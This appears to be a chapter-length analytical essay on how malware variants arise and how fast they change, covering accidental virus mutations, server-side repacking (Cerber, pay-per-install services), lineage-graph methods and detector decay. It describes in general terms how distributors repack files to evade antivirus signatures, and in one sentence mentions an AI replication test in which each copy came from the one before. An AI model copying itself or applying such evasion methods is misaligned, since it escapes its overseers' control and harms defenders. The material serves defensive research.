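The paper's examples include accidental changes that viruses passed on to their copies. One variant of CIH, a Windows virus, arose when random corruption hit a nonessential part of its code. The virus still copied itself, the copies kept the damage, and most scanners missed them. In another case, a bug in Microsoft Word garbled thousands of copies of macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language inside documents. Many kept spreading because their writers had included an instruction to ignore errors, so only the command that copied the virus had to survive intact. The misspelled comment in Hintze's tiny models was also an unplanned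 change that was inherited, but the change to CIH helped the copies that carried it survive.

Accidents like these can build something new only if enough of the changes leave the program working. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite work on simulated organisms suggesting that a population needs 10% to 40% of its mutations to be harmless to evolve easily. They estimate that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates only a fraction of a percent. Macro viruses tolerated more, which is probably why so many copies altered by the Word bug still worked.

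Malware has also changed in function by accident, when one program infected another. A virus called FunLove, which weakened the security of Windows NT, infected QAZ, a worm that gave intruders remote access to a computer. Ször and Ferrie expected the pair to give an attacker more control than QAZ alone. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a virus called Pinfi that infected worms and travelled with them, to the benefit of both. Neither program's author wrote the combination, which could spread as a unit whenever the worm sent out its infected file. This is the closest these viruses have come to unplanned inherited change in what a program can do. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happened.

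### How long a virus generation lasts

Iliopoulos and colleagues also write that computer viruses have generation times many orders of magnitude shorter than those of bacteria. In one long laboratory experiment, *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they estimate that a computer virus could complete that many within weeks at most. Over three weeks, that would require a new generation every 58 seconds. They offer no measurement of any virus's generation time, and the viruses they discuss did not all reproduce at that pace.

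The 1260 virus ran only when someone opened an infected program. It then looked for a program in the current directory to infect, and did not stay in memory afterwards. The new copy could not spread until someone opened the program it had infected. The generation time of such a virus depends on how often people use their programs, and might be hours for a popular program and months for a rarely used one. Starship, a polymorphic virus from around 1992, infected files only as people copied them from the hard disk to a floppy disk, so its generation time depended on how often they did so.

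Zmist is an example of how the number of variants can far exceed the number of generations. In a single run, it searched every drive it could find, and it rewrote its body once per computer rather than once per file. For each suitable program, it had a one in ten chance of scattering jump instructions through the code without infecting the file, and a one in ten chance of inserting its body unencrypted. Otherwise, it inserted an encrypted copy with a new decryptor.

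If Zmist worked through 500 programs on one computer, about 50 would be altered but not infected, 50 would contain the plain body and 400 an encrypted one. A collector would see 500 new hashes, but only about 450 of the files would be offspring, all one generation from the same parent and containing the same version of the body.

Even if an ordinary polymorphic virus reproduced every 58 seconds, it would not evolve at the pace Iliopoulos and colleagues have in mind. After 31,500 generations, its decryptor would look nothing like the original, but the body it decrypts would still be the code its author wrote, apart from any accidental change like the one to CIH.

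## Servers that produce a new file for each download

In server-side polymorphism, a distributor keeps the polymorphic engine on a server, so analysts get only the finished files. This method produces new hashes much faster than most viruses did, but the file on a victim's computer usually does not copy itself.

### One master copy, many downloads

Suppose Teasel's author stops releasing files in batches and instead keeps the master copy of the password stealer on a rented server. A small program there packs it with a new key and puts the result at the web address victims download from. If the program runs every ten minutes, everyone who downloads between runs gets the same file, but if it runs at every request, each victim gets a different one. The author could also pack the files at home and upload them one after another, which would look much the same to an outsider.

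Servers that generate malware variants usually change the file every few minutes, according to MalwareTech's *How Cerber's Hash Factory Works* (2016), a post on a security researcher's blog. The post explains that changing the file at each download would put a heavy load on the server and might exhaust the variations that the method can produce.

However often the server produces a new file, Teasel runs on the victim's machine, sends off the passwords and does not copy itself. Each victim's file comes from the master copy, so a thousand downloads all belong to the same generation. In the AI replication test by Air and colleagues, by contrast, each new copy came from the copy before it.

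Infections can still form chains. If Teasel emailed a download link to everyone in the victim's address book, the first infection would cause the second, and an epidemiologist could measure the interval between them as a generation time for infections. But the second victim's file would still come from the server and would inherit nothing from the first victim's file.

In *Large-Scale Analysis of Malware Downloaders*, Rossow, Dietrich and Bos (2012) contrast worms, which spread on their own, with a newer division of labour in which one group infects computers and others profit from them. They studied 23 downloaders, programs that fetch and install other malware, and found that 11 had operated for at least a year. Distributors replace the individual files far more often than once a year.

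### Six months of downloads from four suppliers

*Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed measurement of how often they do so. A pay-per-install service charges clients a fee to put their programs on other people's computers. At the time of the study, a thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. The service usually pays affiliates to infect computers with its downloader, which then fetches the clients' programs.

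The researchers wrote programs they called milkers, which imitated a downloader's requests and collected the clients' files without installing them. The milkers avoided reporting a successful installation, since that would have earned an affiliate money. From August 2010 to February 2011 the researchers milked three services, LoaderAdv, GoldInstall and Virut, adding a fourth, Zlob, in January. Most requests went through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so that they seemed to come from 15 countries. Zlob appeared to block Tor, so the team reached it from rented cloud computers in two countries.

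The team ran each new file on isolated machines and grouped the files by the network traffic they produced. This works even on packed files, because a repacked program still contacts its owner in the same way. The files from August fell into 57 groups, 35 of which the team could match to known names. About 8% of that month's downloads matched no group because they produced no traffic. The 243 that the team checked by hand were corrupted and did not run.

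In all, 1,060,895 downloads yielded 9,153 distinct files, or one for every 116 downloads. That ratio depends heavily on how often the milkers requested a file. LoaderAdv returned a new file about once every 160 downloads and Zlob once every two, but the team made nearly 700,000 downloads from LoaderAdv and 504 from Zlob.

The repacking intervals are more informative. In August 2010, the average family changed its file at least once every 11 days. The average was 6.5 days for the ten most-downloaded families, excluding kits that many criminals buy and customise.

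| Family | What it did | Distinct files in August 2010 | Average days before repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus | 100 | 0.37 |
| Hiloti | Installed other malware | 43 | 0.76 |
| Palevo2 | General remote control | 21 | 1.77 |
| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.12 |
| LoaderAdv-ack | Installed other malware | 62 | 2.21 |
| Gleishug | Click fraud | 15 | 3.57 |
| Unnamed group B | Unknown | 9 | 4.42 |
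| Unnamed group A | Click fraud | 8 | 7.46 |
| Nuseek | Click fraud | 2 | 14.08 |
| Unnamed group D | Unknown | 1 | 28.22 |

The ten intervals behind the 6.5-day average vary widely, with a median of about 2.9 days. Securitysuite's owners repacked it more than twice a day. Group D raises the average, although the team saw only one file from it all month. The 28 days counted for Group D are the time that file stayed on offer, and the true interval could be longer.

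The intervals also seem to record how long each file stayed available, which isn't always the time between new files. LoaderAdv-ack had 62 files in 31 days, or two new ones a day, yet its average interval is over two days, presumably because the service offered several files at once. The generation time for this family could therefore be read as either half a day or more than two days.

Clients usually repacked their own programs, while the service repacked the downloader that its affiliates spread. Zlob had automated its repacking. The researchers requested one affiliate's downloader from Zlob's website 27 times in a row and received 27 working files, all the same size but with different hashes. They concluded that Zlob apparently repacked the program at each request, which would make the rate of new variants equal to the rate of requests.

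### Cerber and the 15-second hash

The most quoted rate of this kind comes from a ransomware program called Cerber. In June 2016 the security company Invincea investigated an attack in which a malicious Office document had downloaded Cerber from a server. Bisson's *Cerber, the ransomware which talks to you, continues to evolve* quotes the company's account. Its researchers repeated the download and got a file with a different hash, then another, and fifteen seconds later another. They collected more than 40 files, all different.

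A server that produces a new file every 15 seconds produces 5,760 a day. At that rate, 87 servers, each distributing versions of a single program, would produce about as many files as the half million malicious files that Kaspersky reports daily. This assumes that somebody collects every file, which is unlikely because a file that no victim or researcher downloads is not counted.

The 15-second interval may reflect Invincea's test more than the server's behavior. MalwareTech downloaded two files less than a second apart, and they differed. FireEye, another security company, investigated a Cerber campaign it had detected on 10 June and saw the hash change every few seconds. If the server made a new file for every request, the interval depended on how often files were requested. One request a second would then yield 86,400 files a day, and six servers at that rate could match Kaspersky's figure.

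MalwareTech also compared the two files and found that they contained the same code and differed only in a few random bytes in the overlay, which Windows ignores. FireEye saw the appended bytes change too, along with the compilation timestamp, which is easy to fake. Over a couple of hours, MalwareTech saw the files change significantly only a few times, and attributed those changes to ordinary repacking with a new tool.

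Cerber changed at two speeds, and the slower change, repacking, probably did more to hide it than the random bytes that changed more often. MalwareTech argued that random bytes at the end of a file fool no competent scanner, because signatures describe parts of the code or data and not the whole file. *New Cerber ransomware morphs every 15 seconds*, a forum copy of Invincea's post, reports that only four antivirus vendors on VirusTotal detected the new files, although they matched a sample from September 2015. Invincea credited the constant morphing, but repacking is the likelier explanation if MalwareTech is right about how scanners work.

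A new hash is still a nuisance to defenders. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) describes hashing as the usual first step in choosing which files to examine closely, and a file with a new hash always looks unfamiliar at that step. MalwareTech expected the main burden to fall on antivirus systems that automatically upload any file they haven't seen before, because they would collect huge numbers of identical Cerber programs.

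Invincea could not tell whether the server generated the files or a script uploaded them from another machine, as SecurityWeek's *Cerber Ransomware Morphing Every 15 Seconds* also reported. Two different files within a second suggest that the server was making one for each request, but it could also have been sending out files uploaded earlier. Either way, the parent of each file was a program on the distributor's side.

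On the same day, Invincea found a second server that had delivered Cerber. When the researchers returned for more samples, it delivered Dridex, a program that steals banking details, and every download had the same hash. Criminals who seem to have shared suppliers could evidently still choose whether to vary their files automatically.

### Rates reported from 2024 to 2026

Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a more recent case of the same practice on different infrastructure. In late 2025, a fake security app for Android phones asked users to install an "update" from Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets. The update let the attackers watch the screen and steal passwords.

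Bitdefender reports that a new version of the file appeared roughly every 15 minutes. When the company examined the repository, it was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, or saved changes. One new file every 15 minutes would make only about 2,800 in 29 days, while 6,000 commits is about one every seven minutes. A commit can also record a deletion, so the figures would roughly match if the attackers removed each old file in a separate commit.

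Each upload was a newly built app with small variations and the same malicious functions. If they all came from one unchanged code base that was ready on the first day, then by day 29 the average interval between parent and offspring was about two weeks, far longer than seven or fifteen minutes. The repository vanished at the end of December, and another soon appeared with an app called Premium Club, which had a new name and icon but the same underlying code.

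Other distributors vary the file for each visitor. Gootloader is a program that gives criminals a first foothold on a computer, often ahead of ransomware. Walton (2026) found in *Planned failure* that everyone who downloads it receives a unique archive, so searching other computers for a known hash is futile. The script inside the archive also varies. Walton calls this practice hashbusting. Confiant's *How File Hashes Fail As A Malware Detection Heuristic* reports that the more sophisticated groups in malicious advertising also repackage their program so that every download has a different hash and size.

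The security company Acronis measures how long malware samples last instead of how often new ones appear. In the first half of 2024, the average sample lasted 2.3 days, and 82% of samples turned up only once (Acronis, 2024). Pender (2025), also writing for Acronis, reports that the average had fallen to 1.4 days in May 2025 and takes the short life as a sign that attackers use automation to create new variants quickly.

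These averages combine samples seen only once with samples that lasted much longer. If a sample seen once counts as living for one day, the other 18% must have lasted about eight days on average for the 2024 average to be 2.3 days. The average could therefore fall because distributors replaced their files sooner, or only because more of them switched to a new file for each victim.

The lifetimes do help to estimate how many malicious files are in circulation at any moment. Kaspersky's 500,000 a day multiplied by a life of 1.4 to 2.3 days gives between 700,000 and 1.15 million files. The estimate is rough because Acronis and Kaspersky have different customers and Kaspersky's files may not all be new. It also counts files, most of which will never produce further copies.

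### What differs between the files

None of these rates measure how much of a file changes. Vitale and colleagues measured this, but not the timing of the changes. Most of their 66,160 Windows samples reached VirusTotal between August 2021 and March 2022. The researchers sorted the samples into 743 families, took at most 100 from each, and compared every pair within a family across the twelve components of a Windows program. They counted a component as shared if its bytes were identical in at least three quarters of the pairs.

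In 454 families, about three in five, the files shared no component. The test is strict, since changing a single byte makes a component different, so this result doesn't imply thorough rewriting. When the researchers switched to fuzzy hashing, which gives similar results for similar inputs, only about 20 families had nothing in common. They preferred the strict test because fuzzy hashing treated small headers as similar even when important fields differed. Most of the 454 families probably have some nearly identical parts, though perhaps only headers in some cases.

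Repacking is the obvious explanation for so much difference, but it was hard to measure. Two tools that recognise known packers identified 23.7% and 36.5% of the samples as packed. A machine-learning classifier, which can also detect custom packers but may raise false alarms, classified 84.3% as packed. The true figure is probably in between. The known-packer tools found packing almost equally common in families whose files shared a component (40.1%) and families whose files didn't (38.4%), so repacking can't be the whole explanation.

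Vitale and colleagues could attribute the variation to a single cause in only 95 families, or 12.8%. There were also 95 families whose files differed in only one, two or three components. In 49 families exactly one component differed, and in 37 of those it was the overlay, the part that changed in Cerber. Files in a family also vary because the family contains several versions, and the study did not separate differences between versions from differences between variants of one version.

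Once the researchers removed the overlay, 18,315 samples matched another sample. In 13 families, every file was identical apart from the overlay, which looks like Cerber's method. But an overlay can also hold the malware itself. One program that remained after the overlay was removed appeared in 12 different families. It was a standard component of the archive tool 7-Zip that unpacks whatever is attached to it, and the malicious part was in the attachment. Some of the 18,315 matches are therefore copies of the same wrapper around different programs.

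Some variants result from truncation, not from anything a distributor did. Before the comparison, the researchers removed 2,504 truncated files, 3.6% of the original collection. Truncation affected 43% of the families, and in one family, spybot, 80 of the samples were the same file cut off at 80 different points.

At least 20 families were viruses. The researchers ran five samples from each of 70 likely families and checked which ones altered programs already on the machine. In 16 of the 20, the virus placed itself in front of the program it infected, and the original program became the overlay. In two of these, the virus was the same in every file, and the files differed only because the infected programs did. Hashes alone do not distinguish these copies, which the virus made itself, from files generated by a server.

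### What sets the interval

Caballero and colleagues interpret the repacking rate as a measure of how much distributors worry about antivirus signatures. Their data support this. In the same month, the LoaderAdv service delivered both Securitysuite and Rustock. The two families faced much the same antivirus products, but their owners chose different repacking rates, with a new file about every nine hours for one and about every two days for the other.

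A distributor may replace a file once scanners catch it, or on a schedule whether or not anything has caught it. Pay-per-install services also tested new downloaders against antivirus software before release, and they told clients and affiliates not to use free online scanners, which often pass files on to antivirus companies. If antivirus companies took a month to write each signature, distributors would have less reason to repack and would probably do so less often, even if the malware infected just as many people.

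Testing files before release is culling, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, rather than selection, because a file that fails is dropped and the one that passes is not the parent of the next. A distributor might also abandon a packing tool whose output keeps getting caught and stay with one that works. The choice of tool would carry over from batch to batch, so it could improve over time. That would improve the distributor's operation but leave Teasel's own code unchanged, and it would happen only as often as distributors change tools. MalwareTech wrote that distributors update their tools constantly, sometimes more than once an hour, but an update that only restores the disguise brings no lasting improvement.

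Gen Digital's *Promptmorphism* (2026) describes many campaigns in which each target received a slightly different file while the attackers invested mainly in later stages of the attack. Changes to those stages, or to Teasel's master copy, do get passed on. An analyst has to unpack the files and compare the programs inside to find them.

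## Sorting samples into versions and lines of descent

An analyst can unpack a few Teasel files by hand, but a family may have thousands. Haq and colleagues built a system that automates this work. It estimates how many versions a set of malicious files contains and draws a lineage graph, where each point is a version and each arrow leads to a version derived from it. The system uses shared functions to determine the arrows, so the graph shows how code was inherited and is not affected by repacking.

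### From files to versions

The researchers first sort the files into families with AVClass, which reconciles the names that different antivirus products give the same file. Any mistakes in those names carry over into the graph.

They then run each file on a simulated computer and record the run for later replay. During the replay, the system detects when the program executes memory it has just written, as a packed file must do to unpack itself. Each time this happens, the system saves the memory that has changed. Some files unpack in several stages, and one sample went through 215. The saved memory includes code that the program unpacked but did not run, such as a Teasel function for a browser that the simulated computer lacks.

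A disassembler turns the saved bytes into processor instructions, but it also has to find where each function begins, which is harder. Haq and colleagues tested this on 21 ordinary programs wrapped with 18 packers. On average, they recovered 69% of the original functions, and 27% of the functions in the output came from elsewhere, mostly from the packers' own unwrapping code. The saved memory contained all the original code, but the disassembly missed some functions, and for a given program it missed the same ones whichever packer they used. Two files of one version should therefore have the same gaps, and the researchers can still match them.

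Haq and colleagues next give each function a fingerprint by assigning a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiplying the primes together. If "push" is 2, "move" is 3 and "add" is 5, a function consisting of a push, a move, an add and another move gets 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 90. The order of the instructions doesn't affect the result, whereas a hash of the function's bytes would change if two instructions swapped places. The researchers leave out instructions that only fill space. They then sort the function fingerprints and hash the list to get one fingerprint for the whole program. Files with the same program fingerprint count as one version.

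This shortcut makes the job feasible. BinHunt, a tool that compares what two programs do, takes 30 minutes to an hour per pair. Haq and colleagues estimate that comparing every pair this way would take over six months for the 113 files in their smallest family and over 650 years for the 4,000 files in their largest.

The shortcut also affects what counts as a change, because the fingerprint covers the types of instruction but not the numbers, addresses or registers they use. If Teasel's author changes only the address that receives the stolen passwords, the version stays the same, even though every later copy inherits the new address and may last longer because of it. All copies of the metamorphic virus Regswap should count as one version, because only their registers differ. Copies of Evol, whose instructions differ too, would probably look like many versions that do the same thing.

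### Putting the versions in order

The researchers start the graph with the version that has the lowest sum of function count and average distance from the other versions. This choice relies on the observation that programs tend to grow over time. They then repeatedly add the version that shares the most functions with any version already in the graph, and draw an arrow to it from that closest match.

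Suppose Teasel has three versions. Version A has 100 functions. Version B keeps all of them and adds five for stealing cookies. Version C rewrites five of the functions that came from A, keeps B's other 100, and adds three new ones. B shares 100 functions with A and C shares 95, so B joins the graph before C. C shares more functions with B than with A, so its arrow comes from B, giving A → B → C. If the author had instead been stripping the program down, with A as the newest version, the method would probably have drawn the arrows backwards.

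A version can also have more than one parent. For example, if C had more than three functions that were in Teasel's ransomware offshoot but not in B, the researchers would draw a second arrow from the offshoot to C. They treat a version that shares no functions with any earlier one as the start of a separate line.

Haq and colleagues tested the ordering on 631 releases of 13 open-source Windows programs with published version numbers. The method correctly found 471 distinct versions, fewer than the number of releases because a new release does not always change the program. FileZilla's key generator, for example, had 108 releases but only 19 distinct versions.

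Averaged across the 13 programs, the graph put 95% of version pairs in the right order, compared with about 50% for guessing on a straight line of versions. The twelve programs that had developed in straight lines averaged 98%. Notepad++, the only one whose development had branched and merged, scored 64%. FileZilla had never branched, but the method drew 18 extra arrows that wrongly showed its lines of development merging. Seven of the 13 programs came from the PuTTY project and three from FileZilla, so the test covered fewer than 13 independent histories.

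The releases were also unpacked, unlike most malware. To check whether packing mattered, the researchers packed each version of PuTTY with a randomly chosen packer, and the graph came out the same. However, they packed each version only once, so the test could not show how often using two different packers would make one version look like two.

### How many samples make a version

Haq and colleagues' method found 293 versions among 7,793 malware samples from ten families, an average of about 26 samples per version. The ratio varied widely between families.

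| Family | Samples | Versions | Samples per version | Versions with only one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 4,000 | 6 | 667 | 0 |
| Sytro | 1,354 | 6 | 226 | 0 |
| Klez | 750 | 64 | 12 | 47 |
| Urelas | 206 | 123 | 1.7 | 105 |
| All ten families | 7,793 | 293 | 26.6 | 203 |

Allaple accounts for about half the samples, and without it the overall ratio of samples to versions falls to 13. Kaspersky's 500,000 malicious files a day would contain 750 versions at Allaple's ratio and about 300,000 at Urelas's. Either figure could include old versions, because a file made today can contain a program written months ago.

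No single factor converts sample counts into version counts, because repacking, infection and further collecting can all add samples without adding versions. If the researchers had collected another 4,000 Allaple files containing the same six versions, the ratio would have doubled to 1,333 samples per version.

For some families, collecting more samples would probably also uncover more versions. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new version is the number of versions seen exactly once divided by the number of samples collected. This is 51% for Urelas (105 out of 206), 6% for Klez and close to zero for Allaple. Haq and colleagues suggest that Urelas's authors may have experimented a lot, or that the collection was too small to cover the family.

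The ratio also depends on how strictly the researchers compare functions. When Haq and colleagues hashed each function's exact bytes instead of using the prime numbers, Allaple's six versions became 311 and the overall ratio fell from 26.6 to about 10. They prefer the looser test because it found the right number of versions for all 13 open-source programs, while the strict test did so for nine or ten. Most of Allaple's 311 versions are probably copies of one version with trivial differences, though the looser test may have missed some real changes.

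The ten families are not typical either, since the researchers chose families with more than 100 samples and reliable labels. In *Polymorphic Malware Behavior Through Network Trace Analysis*, Deng and Mirkovic started with randomly chosen malware from 2018 and grouped the files by network traffic, as Caballero and colleagues had. Of the 6,595 files that exchanged data with another computer, 4,343 fell into 320 groups and 2,252 matched no group. Counting each unmatched file as its own group gives about 2.6 files per group. A few thousand random files will rarely include many from the same version, so the ratio for malware as a whole is presumably higher.

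Traffic is also only a rough guide to versions. In 262 of the 320 groups, all the files loaded the same Windows system libraries, as copies of one program should, but those groups held only a quarter of the grouped files. The largest of the other groups had 611 files and 91 different sets of libraries. Its files may have shared a communication component while doing different things on the infected computer.

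### Versions that may not be real

Some of the 293 versions may be artifacts of the method. For example, the Picsys family has three versions among 131 samples. The supposed ancestor has five samples and only 16 functions, and the next version has those 16 plus 351 more. Exactly five Picsys samples also showed no sign of unpacking. Haq and colleagues suggest that such samples could be early versions or files that the developers forgot to pack.

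Alternatively, these files may not have unwrapped properly in the test, so the system analyzed only the wrapper. The wrapper's functions would also appear in files that did unwrap, which would explain why the next version contains all 16. Because the method looks for a small starting version, it would tend to place such a file at the root of the family. In IRCbot, another of the ten families, one version has just two functions, which seems too few for a working bot.

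Unpacking fails completely on some files. Themida and VMProtect, two commercial protection tools, translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and include an interpreter to run them. The original instructions never reappear in memory, so the system cannot save them. Malware can also stop early if it detects a simulated computer, though the system often captures the code before that happens.

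Li and colleagues avoid these problems by tracing descent through the source code in their GitHub collection. They found that 13 (65%) of the 20 programs that reused the most code from a worm called Mydoom contained a particular error in measuring the size of data, compared with 7.1% of all the C and C++ programs in the collection. An inherited error like this can reveal ancestry, much as the misspelled comment did in Hintze's models. However, few criminals publish their source code, which limits this method.

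### Steps without dates

Even a perfect lineage graph would not give a generation time. Haq and colleagues ignore the dates on which samples were collected, because collectors do not always find versions in the order in which programmers wrote them. Allaple's six versions form a straight line with five steps from oldest to newest, but the graph does not show whether those steps took a week or several years.

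When a family branches, the number of versions does not give the number of steps from the oldest to the newest either. Klez has 64 versions, so the newest would be 63 steps from the oldest if they formed a single line, but one step away if every later version came directly from the first. Three of the ten families formed straight lines, three more were nearly straight, and IRCbot had several separate lines. In Klez, Urelas and VtFlooder, lines branched and merged.

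Urelas's graph has 213 arrows between 123 versions. If each version had at most one parent, there could be no more than 122 arrows, so at least 91 point to extra parents. Many of those may be false, since the method added 18 false arrows to FileZilla's graph. A generation count for Urelas would be unreliable unless the extra arrows were checked.

Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues noted in *Constructing Computer Virus Phylogenies* (1996) that a computer virus could have several ancestors, because its writer could borrow code from several existing viruses. They compared this to bacteria picking up genes from other bacteria. About 6,000 computer viruses were known at the time, and people were writing three or four new ones a day.

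They looked for strings of at least 20 bytes that appeared in two or more viruses and in no legitimate program. They assumed that each string had been invented only once, so all the viruses containing it had to trace back to one original. Many family histories fit such data, so they searched for the one with the fewest links. They proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large collection. Even in the simpler case where each virus has one parent, the direction of the links was unknown until somebody identified the oldest virus. The approach also treated each virus as a fixed string of bytes, so packing would defeat it.

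*Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2013) uses 114 malware samples whose true history was known, which most studies lack. Its system, iLine, treats every file as a separate version, so it would count a thousand repacked copies of Teasel as a thousand versions. An analyst also has to decide beforehand whether the family branched, because iLine uses different procedures for the two cases.

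Jang and colleagues report 97.8% accuracy for malware that developed in a single line and 72% for malware that branched. The branching result comes from only 30 samples in two families. When they gave iLine the correct dates, its accuracy on those families rose to between 86% and 92%. Dates would therefore help put versions in the right order as well as show how long each step took. The drop for branching malware matches the poor Notepad++ result, so Haq and colleagues' graphs for Klez, Urelas and VtFlooder are probably less accurate than the 95% average implies.

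### Families that grow from leaked source code

Malware for Linux devices such as routers and cameras is easier to study because its authors seldom pack it. Cozzi's doctoral thesis, *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware* (2020), examined 93,652 such samples submitted to VirusTotal between January 2015 and August 2018. Only 6,752 were packed, all with variations of one common packer, and about half the samples still contained their original function names.

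Cozzi first grouped the files by 146 features, including their size, the text inside them and their behaviour when run. This split 13,391 samples of the botnet program Mirai into 654 groups, but the groups often reflected incidental differences, such as whether a file had run successfully in the test. Cozzi got better results by comparing the files' functions, linking each file to close relatives compiled for the same type of processor and treating files with the same set of function names as one candidate version.

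Among the three main families, Gafgyt had 1,428 candidate versions, Mirai had 386 and Tsunami had 210. Dividing each family's samples by these counts gives about 33, 87 and 16 samples per version. These ratios are rough because some files had no usable names. They are high even though the files were rarely packed, partly because malware authors compile the same source code for many types of processor.

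Grooten (2018), in *VB2018 paper*, explains that there are so many versions because people often build new families from leaked or published malware source code. Mirai is the clearest example. Its code leaked soon after the botnet's large attacks in the second half of 2016. Cozzi found leaked or published code matching 240 of the candidate versions, including 140 of Gafgyt. About half of all the samples matched some of this code, but only 740 matched a source completely, so most of the people who took the code had evidently changed it.

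An early version of Tsunami, Kstd, had only two routines for flooding a target with traffic. A later version, Capsaicin, had 16 and also took Mirai's method of choosing random addresses to attack, so it had ancestors in two families. Zbot's authors copied another Tsunami version, Kaiten, and added two flooding routines. In each case the parent was source code that a person downloaded and edited, not a copy already running on an infected router.

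## How fast malware families change over months and years

A lineage graph gives the order of a family's versions but not their dates. In *Lines of Malicious Code*, Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues obtained dates by letting malware update itself while they watched. Criminals who control infected computers often send them new versions of the malware, and an infected test machine receives the same updates.

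The researchers chose 16 samples from 11 families. They ran each one for about 15 minutes a day on a simulated computer, saved the machine's state and continued from there the next day. They limited what the samples could send to the internet to reduce the risk of harm. Between September 2011 and April 2012 they collected 381 distinct files in 1,023 runs. Their system, BEAGLE, copied each program from memory after it had unpacked itself, so repacking alone did not register as a change in the code.

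Lindorfer and colleagues discarded samples that never updated and stopped following any whose servers had been silent for more than two weeks, so their figures describe malware that somebody was actively maintaining.

### A new file every few days

BEAGLE divides the unpacked code into basic blocks, short runs of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish. It matches the blocks of two versions by the types of instruction they contain and their position in the program's structure. The similarity of the versions is then

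similarity = shared / (shared + added + removed).

If Teasel has 100 blocks, and a new version drops five of them and adds ten, the similarity is 95/110, or 86%.

The table shows some of the results. The last column counts only blocks that had not appeared in any earlier version.

| Sample | Days observed | Distinct files | Average days a file lasted | Similarity of consecutive versions | Average new blocks per version |
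|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llac | 32 | 82 | 1.5 | 73% | 3,323 |
| Cycbot | 73 | 69 | 2.0 | 79% | 1,361 |
| GenericTrojan | 76 | 55 | 2.7 | 66% | 4,974 |
| Dapato | 65 | 25 | 4.6 | 89% | 2,403 |
| Gamarue | 78 | 19 | 8.5 | 75% | 2,500 |
| Kelihos | 56 | 8 | 21.0 | 89% | 2,145 |
| ZeuS (six samples) | 57–79 | 4–11 | 5.6–26.7 | 91–94% | 1,911–4,086 |
| Banload | 87 | 3 | 29.3 | 95% | 176 |

Dividing the number of days by the number of files gives the average interval between new files, which ranges from less than half a day for Llac to 29 days for Banload, with a median of about six days across the 16 samples. The shortest intervals are unreliable because the researchers checked only once a day. Llac produced 82 files in 33 runs, so it must often have fetched several at once, and some of those may have been separate components rather than successive versions. Files also overlapped. A new Kelihos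 file appeared about once a week and lasted three weeks on average, so about three were in use at any time.

The similarity figures probably overstate how much malware authors changed their code. In the average Gamarue update, about 12% of blocks were additions and another 12% were removals, and the two shares are nearly equal for most samples. BEAGLE captures only the code in memory during a short run, so a component that is inactive one day counts as removed, then as added when it returns. The last column avoids this problem.

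New code arrived in bursts. Most updates were small, but Llac once gained about 50,000 new blocks, 15 times its average. Lindorfer and colleagues do not report what share of updates contained any new code at all. The small changes accumulated in some families, and by the end of the study Gamarue and one of the ZeuS samples were very different from how they began.

To express this in lines of source code, the researchers compared the compiled and source versions of 150 other malware programs. They estimate that an average update contained 140 to 280 new lines for ZeuS and 100 to 300 for the other families. But at the ratio they use, 50 blocks per line, their data for the other families give averages of 4 to 100 lines. The ratio also looks too high, since a line of source code seldom compiles to more than a few blocks, so the line counts are rough at best.

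### Which parts change

The BEAGLE researchers also wrote rules for 31 behaviours, such as sending spam, searching for a Bitcoin wallet or changing the browser's settings, and traced each one to the functions responsible for it. They published detailed results for two samples. In Gamarue, the code for downloading files hardly changed, while the code for hiding items in the Start menu and for making web requests changed often. One ZeuS sample looked stable overall, but the parts that handled its network connections and downloads changed considerably towards the end of the study.

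These results cover a minority of the code, because malware uses only a few of its capabilities in any one run. The observed behaviours accounted for about 16% of Gamarue's code and 10% of that ZeuS sample's. Changes in the rest would affect the overall similarity but not the similarity of any component.

Some updates seem to have been a response to antivirus software. Lindorfer and colleagues submitted every file to 43 antivirus products. When many of them began to detect the current Kelihos file, it was soon replaced by a new one that few recognised. That timing fits how the pay-per-install clients decided when to repack, although Kelihos's updates also contained new code.

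An update of this kind replaces the program on a computer that is already infected, without creating an additional copy. A criminal with 10,000 infected machines could therefore change the malware on all of them within a day without infecting another. A worm could also go through several generations in a day without any change to its code. If the updated malware spreads from the infected machines, its later copies inherit the new code, but the time between updates depends on the author's schedule, not on how often the program reproduces.

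### How long old signatures keep working

Another way to measure how fast malware changes is to build a tool that recognises current malware and see how long it keeps working without updates. Caballero and colleagues did this with the traffic signatures from their pay-per-install study. Signatures based on downloads from August 2010 matched 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's.

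If the share of corrupted files stayed at August's 8%, the signatures recognised 93% of working downloads in September and 84% in October. At that pace, the rate would have fallen to 50% after about eight months, but two months of data cannot show whether the decline would have continued.

The decline has two causes, which the study does not separate. Existing clients released versions that communicated differently, and the services took on new clients whose malware had never been in the sample. The mix of programs in circulation could also change quickly without any change to the programs themselves. One of LoaderAdv's download addresses switched to ZeuS for 11 hours, and to a rival service's downloader for about three days.

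How long a signature stayed useful also depended on what it described. Lists of the internet addresses that a program contacted were of limited use because criminals kept changing the addresses. Signatures that described the format of the program's messages lasted longer. A family can therefore appear to change quickly or slowly depending on which feature a researcher tracks.

Studies of machine-learning detectors cover longer periods. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, of which roughly 37% were malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, using features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, then tested them on later apps without retraining.

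The detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. One detector scored 97.5% on apps from its training period, an average of 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on those from 2018 to 2025. F1 also tends to fall when malicious apps are scarce, as they were in several of the later years, so the share of malware missed is a better guide. For this detector, that share rose from under 2% to 51% and then to 64% over the same three periods.

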